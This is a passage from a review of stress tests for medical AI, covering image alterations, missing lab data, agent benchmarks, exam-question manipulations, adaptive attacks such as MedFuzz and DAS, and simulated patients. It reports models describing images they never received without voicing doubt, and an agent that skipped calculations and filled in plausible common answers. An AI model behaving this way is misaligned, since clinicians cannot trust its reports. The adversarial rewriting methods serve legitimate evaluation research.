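Patients in real clinics also have skin conditions other than moles and melanomas. The researchers gave the network 132 images of actinic keratoses, which are rough, sun-damaged patches that can become cancerous, and 1,518 of seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths. Neither condition was in the training data. The network's confidence that these were melanomas was about the same as for real melanomas.

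One possible remedy is to let the network abstain. Young and colleagues trained a second set of networks with a "gambler's loss", a scoring rule that lets a network bet on a diagnosis or hold back part of its stake. These networks were no better at predicting which of their diagnoses would be wrong, and they did not reject the unfamiliar keratoses more often than melanomas. Most of the patients in the study were older and white, so these figures may not hold for darker skin.

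### Bone age from hand X-rays

Doctors estimate a child's bone age, or how far the skeleton has matured, from a hand X-ray. The program in the Maryland study won a 2017 contest held by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Its agreement with radiologists was 0.991, where 1 is perfect, according to AuntMinnie's *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues published the full stress test in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, and RSNA (2024) lists it on the program's information page.

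The researchers used more than 1,400 films from the contest's validation set and more than 1,200 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a separate collection. They rotated and flipped the films, adjusted brightness, contrast and resolution, swapped black and white, and added a left-right marker. Such variations occur in hospitals, as the reversed films from Mount Sinai's emergency department showed.

The program's estimates varied substantially when the researchers altered the films. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* reports clinically significant errors in 57% of the program's interpretations of the Digital Hand Atlas films. That figure may instead be the share of alterations that changed the rate of serious errors, which would be a much less alarming result.

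Training on altered films might help. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024), a conference abstract, describes a new bone-age network whose estimates were off by 5.6 months on average under heavy alteration, compared with a published figure of 6.8 months for the contest winner. However, the network's developers altered the test films with the same procedure they had used in training, so the result is weak evidence about faults the procedure left out, such as a plaster cast or a new type of scanner.

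### Scans that agents misread without any added fault

The skin and hand programs each did one job. By 2026, researchers were also testing AI agents, general-purpose language models that can open files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Microsoft Research, gave six agents sets of ten tasks with CT scans, MRI scans and pathology slides.

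The best agents passed 9 of the 10 pathology tasks, which involved picking out the tumour areas of a slide. No agent passed more than 3 of the 10 CT tasks or 2 of the 10 MRI tasks. The CT standard was strict, since an agent had to detect and label every abnormality correctly to pass a task. In the runs that Liu and colleagues reviewed, the agents loaded the scans, inspected individual slices and enlarged parts of them, but their answers still differed from the reference labels.

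These scans were not blurred or rotated, so the results do not measure robustness. A robustness test could find only a limited drop in accuracy, because an agent that fails on seven of ten intact scans gives few correct answers that degraded images could change.

### Why a missing value carries information

Health records have faults that images don't, most commonly missing data. Unlike a missing piece of a picture, a missing blood test can reflect a doctor's decision not to order it. If a patient has no result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, it is usually because nobody thought the patient looked ill enough to need the test.

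Take an invented ward with 1,000 patients, where doctors order a lactate test for 200:

| | Patients | Later deteriorate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate ordered | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Lactate not ordered | 800 | 16 | 2% |

A model trained on this ward can learn that patients with a lactate result are at ten times the risk, without using the value of the result. Its predictions will be fairly accurate there, partly because they repeat what the doctors had already noticed. This is a particular problem for sepsis alerts, which are supposed to warn staff about patients they aren't yet worried about.

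Suppose a second hospital with similar patients tests everyone on arrival. 5.6% of them (56 of 1,000) will deteriorate, but a model that relies on whether a test result exists would estimate every patient's risk at 20%. Filling in missing results with the average doesn't solve the problem either, because that average comes from patients who looked ill enough to test.

Informative gaps also complicate the stress test. Deleting half of the lactate results at random leaves 900 patients without a result, of whom 36 deteriorate. The risk in this group therefore doubles from 2% to 4%, while the model still uses 2%. Random deletion imitates a broken data feed fairly well, but it is a poor imitation of doctors ordering half as many tests, because they would skip the patients who worried them least. If the 100 patients they still tested included 30 of those who later deteriorated, the risk among the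 other 900 would be 2.9% (26 of 900).

### A false recommendation in a discharge summary

A record can also be complete but wrong. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether language models detect such errors. They inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient goes home. They also used health posts from Reddit and simulated cases. A commentary reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

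The researchers presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten more times with a named fallacy, such as an appeal to authority. They asked each model whether the recommendation was medically correct, whether the text contained fabricated content and whether it contained a logical fallacy.

Models failed to challenge false medical claims about 46% of the time when the claims were written in clinical language and about 9% of the time when they were in casual language, according to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, says in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that for these models, "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written."

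The gap between 46% and 9% doesn't establish that writing style made the difference, because the discharge summaries and the Reddit posts contained different false claims. These ranged from daily cold milk for bleeding in the oesophagus to rectal garlic for the immune system. The milk advice is harder to recognise as false than the garlic advice in any style of writing. A cleaner test would put the milk advice in a Reddit post and the garlic advice in a discharge summary.

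The versions with fallacies come closer to this because they change only the argument around the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim. The exceptions were appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments, but the reported increase was only about three percentage points, though Science-Based Medicine describes it as dramatic. None of these comparisons tests clinical style directly, so it is unknown how much of the 37-point gap comes from style.

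With some exceptions, larger models accepted fewer false claims. But a low acceptance rate alone doesn't make a model useful. According to HealthExec, every prompt in the study contained misinformation, so a model that objected to every recommendation would have had a perfect score. On a ward, that model would also object to correct prescriptions, and staff would soon ignore it. Measuring how often models object to correct recommendations would require a matching set of discharge summaries without false information.

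### Negated, historical and family findings

A system can attach a finding to the wrong person or time even when every statement in the record is true. A doctor might write that a patient denies chest pain, has a sister who had a heart attack at 45, and may need a statin if her cholesterol stays high. A search of these notes for "heart attack" will return a match, though the patient has never had one.

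Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, tested this with 400 questions about 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The questions fall into nine categories, including negated findings, past conditions, family history and changes between admissions. Stinard also built a system that labels each fact in the notes as present, absent, past, belonging to a relative and so on. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questions with different kinds of help:

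| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No patient record | 21.8% |
| Passages from a standard text search | 52.0% |
| Labelled facts | 46.2% |
| Labelled facts, selected by type of question | 60.2% |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2% |

The 21.8% comes from a condition in which the model had no chart, so the last row is a better measure of how well it reads charts. With every note available, the model still got about two questions in five wrong, and it was right on only 18% of questions about a patient's current state.

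Labels alone did not raise overall accuracy. They raised accuracy by 22.7 points on questions about negation but lowered it by 45 points on questions about the order of events. Overall accuracy improved only when the system also used the type of question to choose which facts to retrieve, for example by excluding past conditions when the question was about the present.

A program scored these answers by looking for keywords, and it agreed with a physician only 54.2% of the time. Stinard therefore gives more weight to a comparison in which two outside physicians judged answers to 50 questions, each answered once by the model without a record and once by the full system. The physicians jointly judged 12 of the model's answers and 23 of the full system's answers correct. In 19 of the 50 pairs, only one answer was correct, and in 15 of those it came from the full system.

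McNemar's test compares the same cases under two conditions, and here it uses only those 19 pairs. If the system made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favor either condition, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would happen about 1.9% of the time. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but we would expect having a record to help. A fairer comparison is with a more advanced text search, which the system beats by 8.8 points on the keyword score.

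The most useful finding is that the answer key had many errors. Stinard, an emergency physician, checked a sample and judged 56% of the reference answers defective, and the outside reviewers found even more. Software had produced most of the key from the notes, and it made the same kinds of errors that the test was supposed to catch. It treated "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition, when clinicians usually mean that it is chronic. In eight questions, the key attributed to the patient a disease that the notes listed under family history.

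The paper discloses that Stinard designed the test, built the system, generated the first answers, and founded a company exploring a product based on the system. *ClinicalBench* gives good reason to have physicians check an automated answer key, but its evidence for the size of any system's advantage is rather weak.

### Agents that have to search the record

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) tested models on gathering the information needed for a diagnosis, as doctors must do in a clinic. The study used 2,400 real hospital cases of four common abdominal conditions, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. The models started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before making a diagnosis. They did worse than physicians, often did not follow diagnostic guidelines,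 and could change their diagnosis when the same information arrived in a different order. The models were open and based on Llama 2, which is now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest.

*HealthAgentBench* makes similar demands of current agents in 75 tasks across nine categories. An agent receives instructions and a folder of raw data, and must decide which files to open, what to query and what programs to write. Scoring is all or nothing, so a corrected X-ray report, for example, fails if it contains one clinically significant error.

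| Agent | Tasks passed (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 32.0% |

Each agent had one attempt per task, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the top score runs from about 46% to 68%. Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场"* (2026) reported in July that an earlier version of the test had 54 tasks and a best score of about 42%. Liu and colleagues have since changed both the tasks and the agents, so the two top scores cannot be used to measure the rate of progress.

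The category closest to a stress test uses hospital records in which the researchers planted errors. According to Sina, these include physically impossible measurements, contradictory personal details and conflicts between tables. The agent has to search eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total, without being told which kinds of error to look for. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 4 of the 8 tasks. The agents were better at building models to predict patients' future diagnoses or survival. All six passed at least 7 of those 11 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed all 11.

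Liu and colleagues also varied the workload. They gave agents 51 questions about hospital records in five separate tasks, and then the same 51 in a single task. Opus 5.5 answered all of them correctly both ways. Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in the separate tasks but 27 in the single task, where it left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. A hospital would have trouble noticing this, because its staff would be more likely to check a blank field than a plausible number.

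Two other tests of agents on medical records gave similar results. In *PhysicianBench*, the best of 13 agents succeeded at 46% of tasks on its first attempt. *MedUIGym* (2026) had twelve models operate a simulated hospital record system through its screens, and they had difficulty with tasks that combined reviewing the chart, deciding on treatment and writing it up. Letting the models reason more helped on only some tasks.

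### Synthetic faults and naturally poor data

Synthetic faults give the tester control. When Young and colleagues rotated a photograph, nothing else about it changed, so they could attribute any changed decision to the rotation. A tester who plants errors in records knows how many there are and can count the ones an agent misses, whereas nobody has a complete list of the genuine errors in a hospital's database.

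Synthetic faults leave out the connection between a fault and the patient. Someone struggling to breathe may move during an X-ray, lie down for it, and have a doctor who orders every available blood test. In real data, blur, posture and the pattern of missing results are therefore correlated with severe illness. A tester who blurs films at random breaks that connection, and so can't measure how a system performs on the patients most likely to have bad films. The tester also can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

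Naturally poor data keeps these connections but has no clean version for comparison. If a classifier is less accurate on blurred photographs from a clinic, the blur may be responsible, or the patients in those photographs may be harder to diagnose. Researchers also tend to exclude such data. *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* used X-rays from 7,189 children, after excluding films that were severely malpositioned, overexposed or underexposed, the natural counterparts of the Maryland researchers' rotations and brightness changes.

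Young and colleagues had more than one photograph from the same visit for 79 lesions in the teledermatology set. The lesion was identical each time, but the angle, magnification and lighting varied as they do in a working clinic. The network gave inconsistent decisions for 24 of the 79 (30%), about twice the share after synthetic alterations. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different lesions and a view through a dermoscope differs greatly from an ordinary photograph. But it is a good reason to doubt that rotating and brightening images exaggerates the problem. Repeat photographs can't show which difference changed a decision, so a developer would need the synthetic versions to find out what to fix.

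Some differences between clinics come from their patients rather than from faults in images or records. *digiBONE*, a bone-age tool for Indian children, is an existing network retrained on X-rays of Indian children. It made smaller errors than the original network. A stress test that only rotated or darkened the old films would not have revealed this difference, because the films would still have come from the same children.

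## Stress tests that remove or alter parts of exam questions

Young and colleagues rotated photographs of moles, which did not change the right answer. Removing a photograph does change it, because the model then has nothing to base a diagnosis on and the sensible reply is that the picture is missing. Exam questions suit this kind of test because they have separate parts (a history, an image, a list of options), and a researcher can change one without changing the others.

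Gu and colleagues ran six such tests on leading models. They released the work as a preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness*, in September 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The study's figures below come from the preprint. Most of the questions come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, a public quiz in which readers diagnose a patient from a picture, and from a similar series in the medical journal *JAMA*.

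### Removing the image

The first test removed the images from 743 *NEJM* questions and 1,141 *JAMA* questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the *NEJM* set and from 86.59% to 82.91% on the *JAMA* set. The small drop on the *JAMA* set does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the model, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues found that the text alone was enough to answer most of those questions.

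The second test therefore used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. Each has five options, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | 743 NEJM questions, with image | Without | 175 image-dependent questions, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
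| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly (37.71%), far too many to be luck, since chance would give about 35. One question consists only of "What is the diagnosis?" and five diseases: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the picture, GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini all correctly chose dermatomyositis. The quiz may have been in their training data, or they may have made a reasonable guess, since dermatomyositis causes a distinctive rash that would suit a picture quiz.

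### Reordering and replacing the options

The next two tests help to show where the extra correct answers came from. Gu and colleagues shuffled the options of the same 175 questions, then replaced between one and four of the wrong options with other diseases, always keeping the right one. In a further version, they replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Options | Without image | With image |
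|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option becomes "unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three replaced | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The drop after reordering is weak evidence for Gu and colleagues' interpretation that models rely on the position of the answer. The drop amounts to ten questions, while GPT-5 gained eight with the image and o4-mini's score without images didn't change. Swings of that size in both directions look a lot like noise. These are also net changes, so the share of answers that changed could be much higher.

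Replacing the wrong options gives a clearer result. Without images, GPT-5's score fell steadily to exactly the level of chance as more were replaced, although the right answer was still on the list. The model must therefore have been relying on the original combination of options. It may have remembered that combination from the public quiz, or the original wrong options may have been easy to eliminate. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but both mean that a correct answer to the original question is poor evidence that a model can read the image.

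The same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9% when the image was included. The quiz's editors had presumably chosen diseases that look alike, and the substitutes were easier to rule out from the image. The higher score is evidence that the model does use the image.

The result for "unknown" has a simpler explanation than the preprint's suggestion that models eliminate options by pattern. A model that never picks "unknown" has four options left instead of five, which raises its expected score from guessing from 20% to 25%, close to GPT-5's gain of 5.2 points. The scoring is also inconsistent. Gu and colleagues counted the original diagnosis as correct in their accuracy figures, but their printed examples mark "unknown" as the right choice when there is no image. GPT-4o chose "unknown" in one of those examples, which the accuracy figure would count as an error.

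### Swapping the image

In the fifth test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a different answer option. For example, if the new image shows endocarditis, the correct answer changes from dermatomyositis to endocarditis. Accuracy fell from 83.33% to 51.67% for GPT-5, from 80.83% to 47.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71.67% to 37.50% for o4-mini, but rose from 36.67% to 41.67% for GPT-4o.

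The preprint attributes the drop to memorised links between pictures and answers, but memorisation doesn't explain all of the results. A model that had only memorised the original answers would have scored zero on the new images, and GPT-5 got about half of them right. Of the nine swapped images in the printed examples, GPT-5 identified five, gave the original answer for two, and chose another incorrect disease for each of the other two. When a picture of a cerebral aneurysm replaced one of a Chiari malformation (a defect at the base of the skull), all five models answered "Paget disease", which memorisation doesn't explain because it was neither the old answer nor the new one.

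The new pictures may have been harder to read. NEJM's editors choose images that teach a diagnosis well, whereas Gu and colleagues found their replacements through Google Image Search and checked by hand that each matched its disease. Doctors would have to read both sets to show whether the models did worse because they had memorized the originals or because the new pictures were harder. If the doctors' accuracy also fell by 30 points, the models' drop would be little evidence of memorization.

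### Auditing the reasoning

The sixth test examined the models' explanations. Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. Gu and colleagues then read the explanations and found three recurring problems. Some explanations reached the right answer by describing features that were not in the image. Others misread the image at the start and then built a careful argument on that mistake. Others had readable steps that had little to do with the answer.

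The audit illustrates these problems with examples, so it is better evidence that they occur than of how often they occur. It still gives clinicians a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as a check on the diagnosis, because a model can give the same kind of explanation for a right answer, a wrong answer, or an answer about an image it never received.

### Guessing and refusing

Gu and colleagues treat an answer given without the image as a failure, but they instructed the model to reply only with the letter and text of an option. Because the model was told to choose an option, its answer does not show that it was confident.

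GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it mostly refused to answer. In two of the three printed examples it replied that it couldn't view the image, and in the third it guessed wrong. Refusing lowers an exam score, but it may well be safer in a clinic. GPT-5 guessed correctly on 66 questions whose images had been removed, but it also made as many as 109 wrong diagnoses on such questions.

The preprint's overall robustness score averages the first five tests, and its first component wrongly penalizes models for depending on the image. That component subtracts points when accuracy falls after the image is removed, while the second subtracts points when accuracy without the image stays above chance. By the published formulas, GPT-4o loses 0.12 on the first component and nothing on the second, while GPT-5 loses 0.07 on the first and 0.22 on the second.

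A fairer test would let the model answer in its own words. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 open questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image, options or further instructions. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The exam format therefore makes the problem worse but does not create it. The fracture question is still leading, however, because it implies that there is both an image and a fracture.

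The findings that Gemini 3 Pro invented were also often of serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked it to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but overall the model named diseases more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image fails to upload, a healthy person could therefore be diagnosed with a serious disease and referred to a surgeon.

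A model's confidence can also indicate that it is guessing, but a test that records only the chosen answer will miss this. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 70 cases, including 18 in which none of the listed diagnoses was correct. The model had to choose one anyway. Its confidence was at least 90% in 22 of the 52 cases that had a correct option, but in only one of the 18 that did not, although 18 cases is a small sample.

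Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the guessing to training. Developers train a model to predict the answer *A* from a question *Q* and an image *V*. The loss is the penalty for poor predictions, and a model that makes the best use of the text but ignores the image pays only this much more than the best possible model:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{text only}} - \text{loss}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

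The right-hand side is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question's wording nearly determines the answer, this term is close to zero, and training can barely favour a model that uses the image. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never rewards a model for declining to answer.

Ahmed and colleagues added cases with blank images, images from another field and wrong images from the same field to the training of ten models. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid. One model, trained four times with different random numbers, declined on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the run. A hospital would probably accept a rate of 3.5% but not 25%.

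### Attacks that adapt to the model

The tests described so far make the same changes for every model, whereas an adaptive test chooses each change based on the model's last answer. Pan, Jian and colleagues published an adaptive test called DAS in *Nature Health* in July 2026. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an account by MCML, the lead researchers' German research centre, describes how it works. When a model answers a medical question correctly, software alters the question and asks again. It may change the patient's tone, invert the logic so that the model has to pick the opposite answer, or add an irrelevant detail, such as a patient with a minor rash mentioning that his father recently had a heart attack. MCML reports that these changes frequently made models fail.

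"Frequently" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer, independently of the others. After ten rewrites, the attacker would have broken about 65% of the initially correct answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A patient who describes the rash once would face an error rate of about 10%. The 65% measures the worst case the attacker can find in ten tries, and most patients aren't trying to mislead the model, so it is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

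Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz*, an older adaptive test, shows how losses build up over repeated attacks. GPT-4 rewrote MedQA questions based on the tested model's reasoning and confidence. GPT-4 had access to its earlier attempts, while the tested model received each new version without any history. The process stopped at the first wrong answer or after a set number of attacks.

| Model | Original accuracy | After 1 attack | After 4 attacks | Initially correct answers lost |
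|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% | 24% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% | 49% |
| Meditron | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% | 72% |

The score can only go down, because the attacker rewrites only the questions the model answered correctly. A program guessing at random among four options would start at 25%, drop to about 6% after one attack and reach 0.1% after four. This is how Meditron, a medical language model, ended up well below chance. Microsoft Research compares a score after four attacks with the 76.6% that people average on the ordinary exam, which is misleading because those people didn't face an attacker who could keep rewriting a question until they got it wrong.

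Microsoft Research suggests that later attacks have less effect and that accuracy may level off. Claude Sonnet's results fit this reasonably well, but GPT-4's losses grew from 1.8 points in the second round to 3.5 in the third and 6.9 in the fourth. Because GPT-4's accuracy showed no sign of levelling off, its final score depends on how many rounds the researchers run.

Adaptive tests must also ensure that a rewrite doesn't change the right answer. In the published *MedFuzz* example, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. The attacker described his family as poor and fond of herbal remedies, details that appeal to stereotypes and should not affect the diagnosis. But it also added a sibling with an inherited blood disorder and parents from a region where haemoglobin C, one of the wrong options, is more common. A doctor should weigh these last two details as evidence, even though the sickle-shaped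 cells in the boy's blood still support the original answer. A clinician needs to check rewrites like this before anyone counts a changed answer as an error.

Adaptive attacks remain useful for finding faults. A fixed set of altered questions becomes less useful once it is public, because developers can train on it, but an attacker can write new ones. Developers can also learn what to fix from the rewrites that succeed. To estimate how often the faults would occur in use, researchers would have to write the distracting details in advance, include them as often as real patients mention them, and ask each question once.

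### Replacing the correct answer

Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". In the example given in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, the correct answer had been "Reassurance". A model that understands why the patient needs only reassurance should reject the remaining options, but one that relies on a familiar pairing of question and answer no longer has that answer to choose. All six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored lower on the altered questions, although the researchers had prompted them to reason step by step.

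The same substitution has a large effect outside medicine. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), it cut average accuracy from about 63.2% to 28.5%. Extra training on questions of this type raised accuracy to 57.7%, which means much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the format.

The substitution also makes the question legitimately harder. A doctor can choose "Reassurance" by judging it better than the alternatives, but choosing "None of the other answers" requires being sure that every alternative is wrong, and in medicine a second-best test or treatment is often defensible. A drop in accuracy therefore reflects both lost pattern matching and a harder task, and only a comparison with doctors on the same altered questions could separate the two.

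Two studies from October 2026 refine the method. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) puts the new option where the old answer was and reports accuracy separately for questions the model originally got right, which excludes cases where it never knew the answer. In the rheumatology study, the researchers added "none of the above" to every case, including the 52 with a correct diagnosis on the list. One model chose it indiscriminately, which would have earned full marks on a test containing only altered questions. The extra option also changed some answers in the 52 cases where it was wrong.

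### Whether the results hold for newer models

These models are old, so the results may not apply to newer ones. *MedFuzz* attacked GPT-4, Bedi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and Gu and colleagues' newest model was GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the six tests, DAS or *MedFuzz* on the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unknown how much those models' accuracy would fall.

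The objection has less force against the findings about the questions themselves. If the answer options in an image question reveal the correct answer, a newer model will be able to use them too, probably more easily. Asadi and colleagues trained a deliberately weak model, a text-only program with 3 billion parameters, on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows that the questions contain clues to their answers, but not that general-purpose models use the same clues, because those models haven't had that training.

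Partial repeats have given mixed results on how the models behave. Asadi and colleagues tested later versions on the 2,000 questions of MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam with images and five options per question. The last column below shows the score without images divided by the score with them, after subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from each score.

| Model | Without images | With images | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
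|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues report that models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images across six benchmarks, but they do not subtract chance. Part of that accuracy is luck, especially on VQA-RAD, where the questions are yes-or-no and guessing would get half of them right. They also write that every model's accuracy without images exceeded what the images added, but by their own counts, images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's base of 37.9 on this exam. Gemini 3 Pro depended more on the images than the older Gemini model did.

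They then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without its image, leaving 514 of the 2,000. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 65.5% to 41.1%. This filter removes lucky guesses as well as easy questions, and three models guessing at random would eliminate 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³). On a microscopy exam, the same procedure left GPT-5.1 with 15.4%, which is below chance. The remaining questions tend to be those whose wrong options models often choose, so GPT-5.1's score on them probably understates how well it reads images.

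Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend more on how its developers trained it than on its age. GPT-4o refused where the newer GPT-5 guessed. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) asked models whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray, then removed the X-ray. Google's Gemma-4-26B declined every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers, but it said "yes" only 1.6% of the time. It was answering "no" almost by default rather than inventing an image, which is correct whenever the finding is absent but would miss nearly every patient who had it.

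Outside medicine, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 science questions without the accompanying images. Only 9.2% of the answers pointed out that an image was missing.

MedGuard, a newer medical test described in UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), covers more kinds of alteration. Its 1,000 safety questions include some with misspelled records, everyday wording or false statements that the model should challenge. All 16 models did worse on the safety questions overall than on ordinary medical knowledge questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap does not measure how much a misspelling lowers a model's score. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the safety questions and on average beat the four models chosen for comparison, so the questions are not simply too hard for people. Instructing the models to behave safely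 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

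## Stress tests with incomplete histories and unclear patients

An exam question supplies a patient history that usually contains every fact a doctor needs, even if it is badly spelled. In a clinic, the history comes from a patient, who may forget when the pain began, call diabetes "sugar" or keep quiet about drinking. A system that talks to patients has to draw out the facts before it can reason about them.

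CRAFT-MD, a test that researchers at Harvard and Stanford published in January 2025, turned written cases into conversations. According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers tested four language models on 2,000 vignettes from primary care and 12 specialties. One AI program played the patient, another graded the final diagnosis, and human experts reviewed the results. All four models did well on exam-style questions. Their accuracy fell when the researchers removed the answer options, and it was lower when the models held a conversation than when they read a summary of one.

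If a summary contains the same facts as the conversation, any drop in performance from the summary to the conversation must come from the facts being scattered over many turns. The models also often failed to ask the right questions, so some facts never came up. A developer would fix these two problems differently.

CRAFT-MD uses software as the patient because it takes less time than using people, according to *Harvard Medical School*. It processed 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus about 15 hours of expert review. The researchers estimate that people would need 500 hours to play the patients and another 650 to grade the conversations.

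*MTDiag* (2026), a collection of diagnostic dialogues, cites a review of 39 benchmarks in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions and roughly 45% on practical diagnosis. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose when they have to diagnose through conversation.

### How a simulated patient works

Early simulated patients were lookup tables that could answer only yes or no. In *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023), a language model played the patient from a script, which allowed ordinary conversation. But such a patient, like the one in *ProMed*, still presents a clear case. A stress test also needs a way to make the patient's account unclear, and a check that doing so hasn't changed the underlying illness.

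In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) built a simulator with both incomplete histories and unclear patients. It starts with a hidden case file that lists the patient's symptoms, medicines, medical conditions, past procedures, allergies and diagnosis. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, plays the patient and sees everything in the file except the diagnosis. It is instructed to answer only what the doctor asks, in under 50 words.

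A noise setting then controls how the patient talks. There are six types of noise, each with levels from 0 (an ideal patient) to 4 (extreme):

| Type of noise | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Unsure of dates by a day or two | Mixes up the order of events |
| Health literacy | Mostly accurate descriptions | Very basic words, points vaguely |
| Emotional state | Slightly worried | Exaggerates every symptom |
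| Communication style | Drifts off topic, then returns | Keeps changing the subject |
| Social and cultural | Hesitates over very sensitive topics | Denies drinking or drug use until asked with empathy |
| Cognitive processing | Mentions something read online | Insists on a self-diagnosis |

A language model told to act confused may invent symptoms, so a second step checks every reply before the doctor model receives it. The software splits the reply into medical claims, looks each one up in a large medical vocabulary and compares it with the case file. If the patient takes metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, "my blood pressure pill" passes, but "my diabetes pill" fails and the patient model has to rewrite the reply. After two failed rewrites, the software substitutes a stock answer with no medical content. It also rejects omissions that the noise setting doesn't explain.

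Mansouri and colleagues tested the check on 200 claims that two clinicians had labelled. It caught 71 of the 79 invented claims and wrongly blocked 5 of the 121 true ones. Without any check, the simulated patient made up symptoms at a rate of 24.2%. A simpler check without the medical vocabulary reduced this to 17.8%, and the full check to 6.7%.

### What VeriSim found

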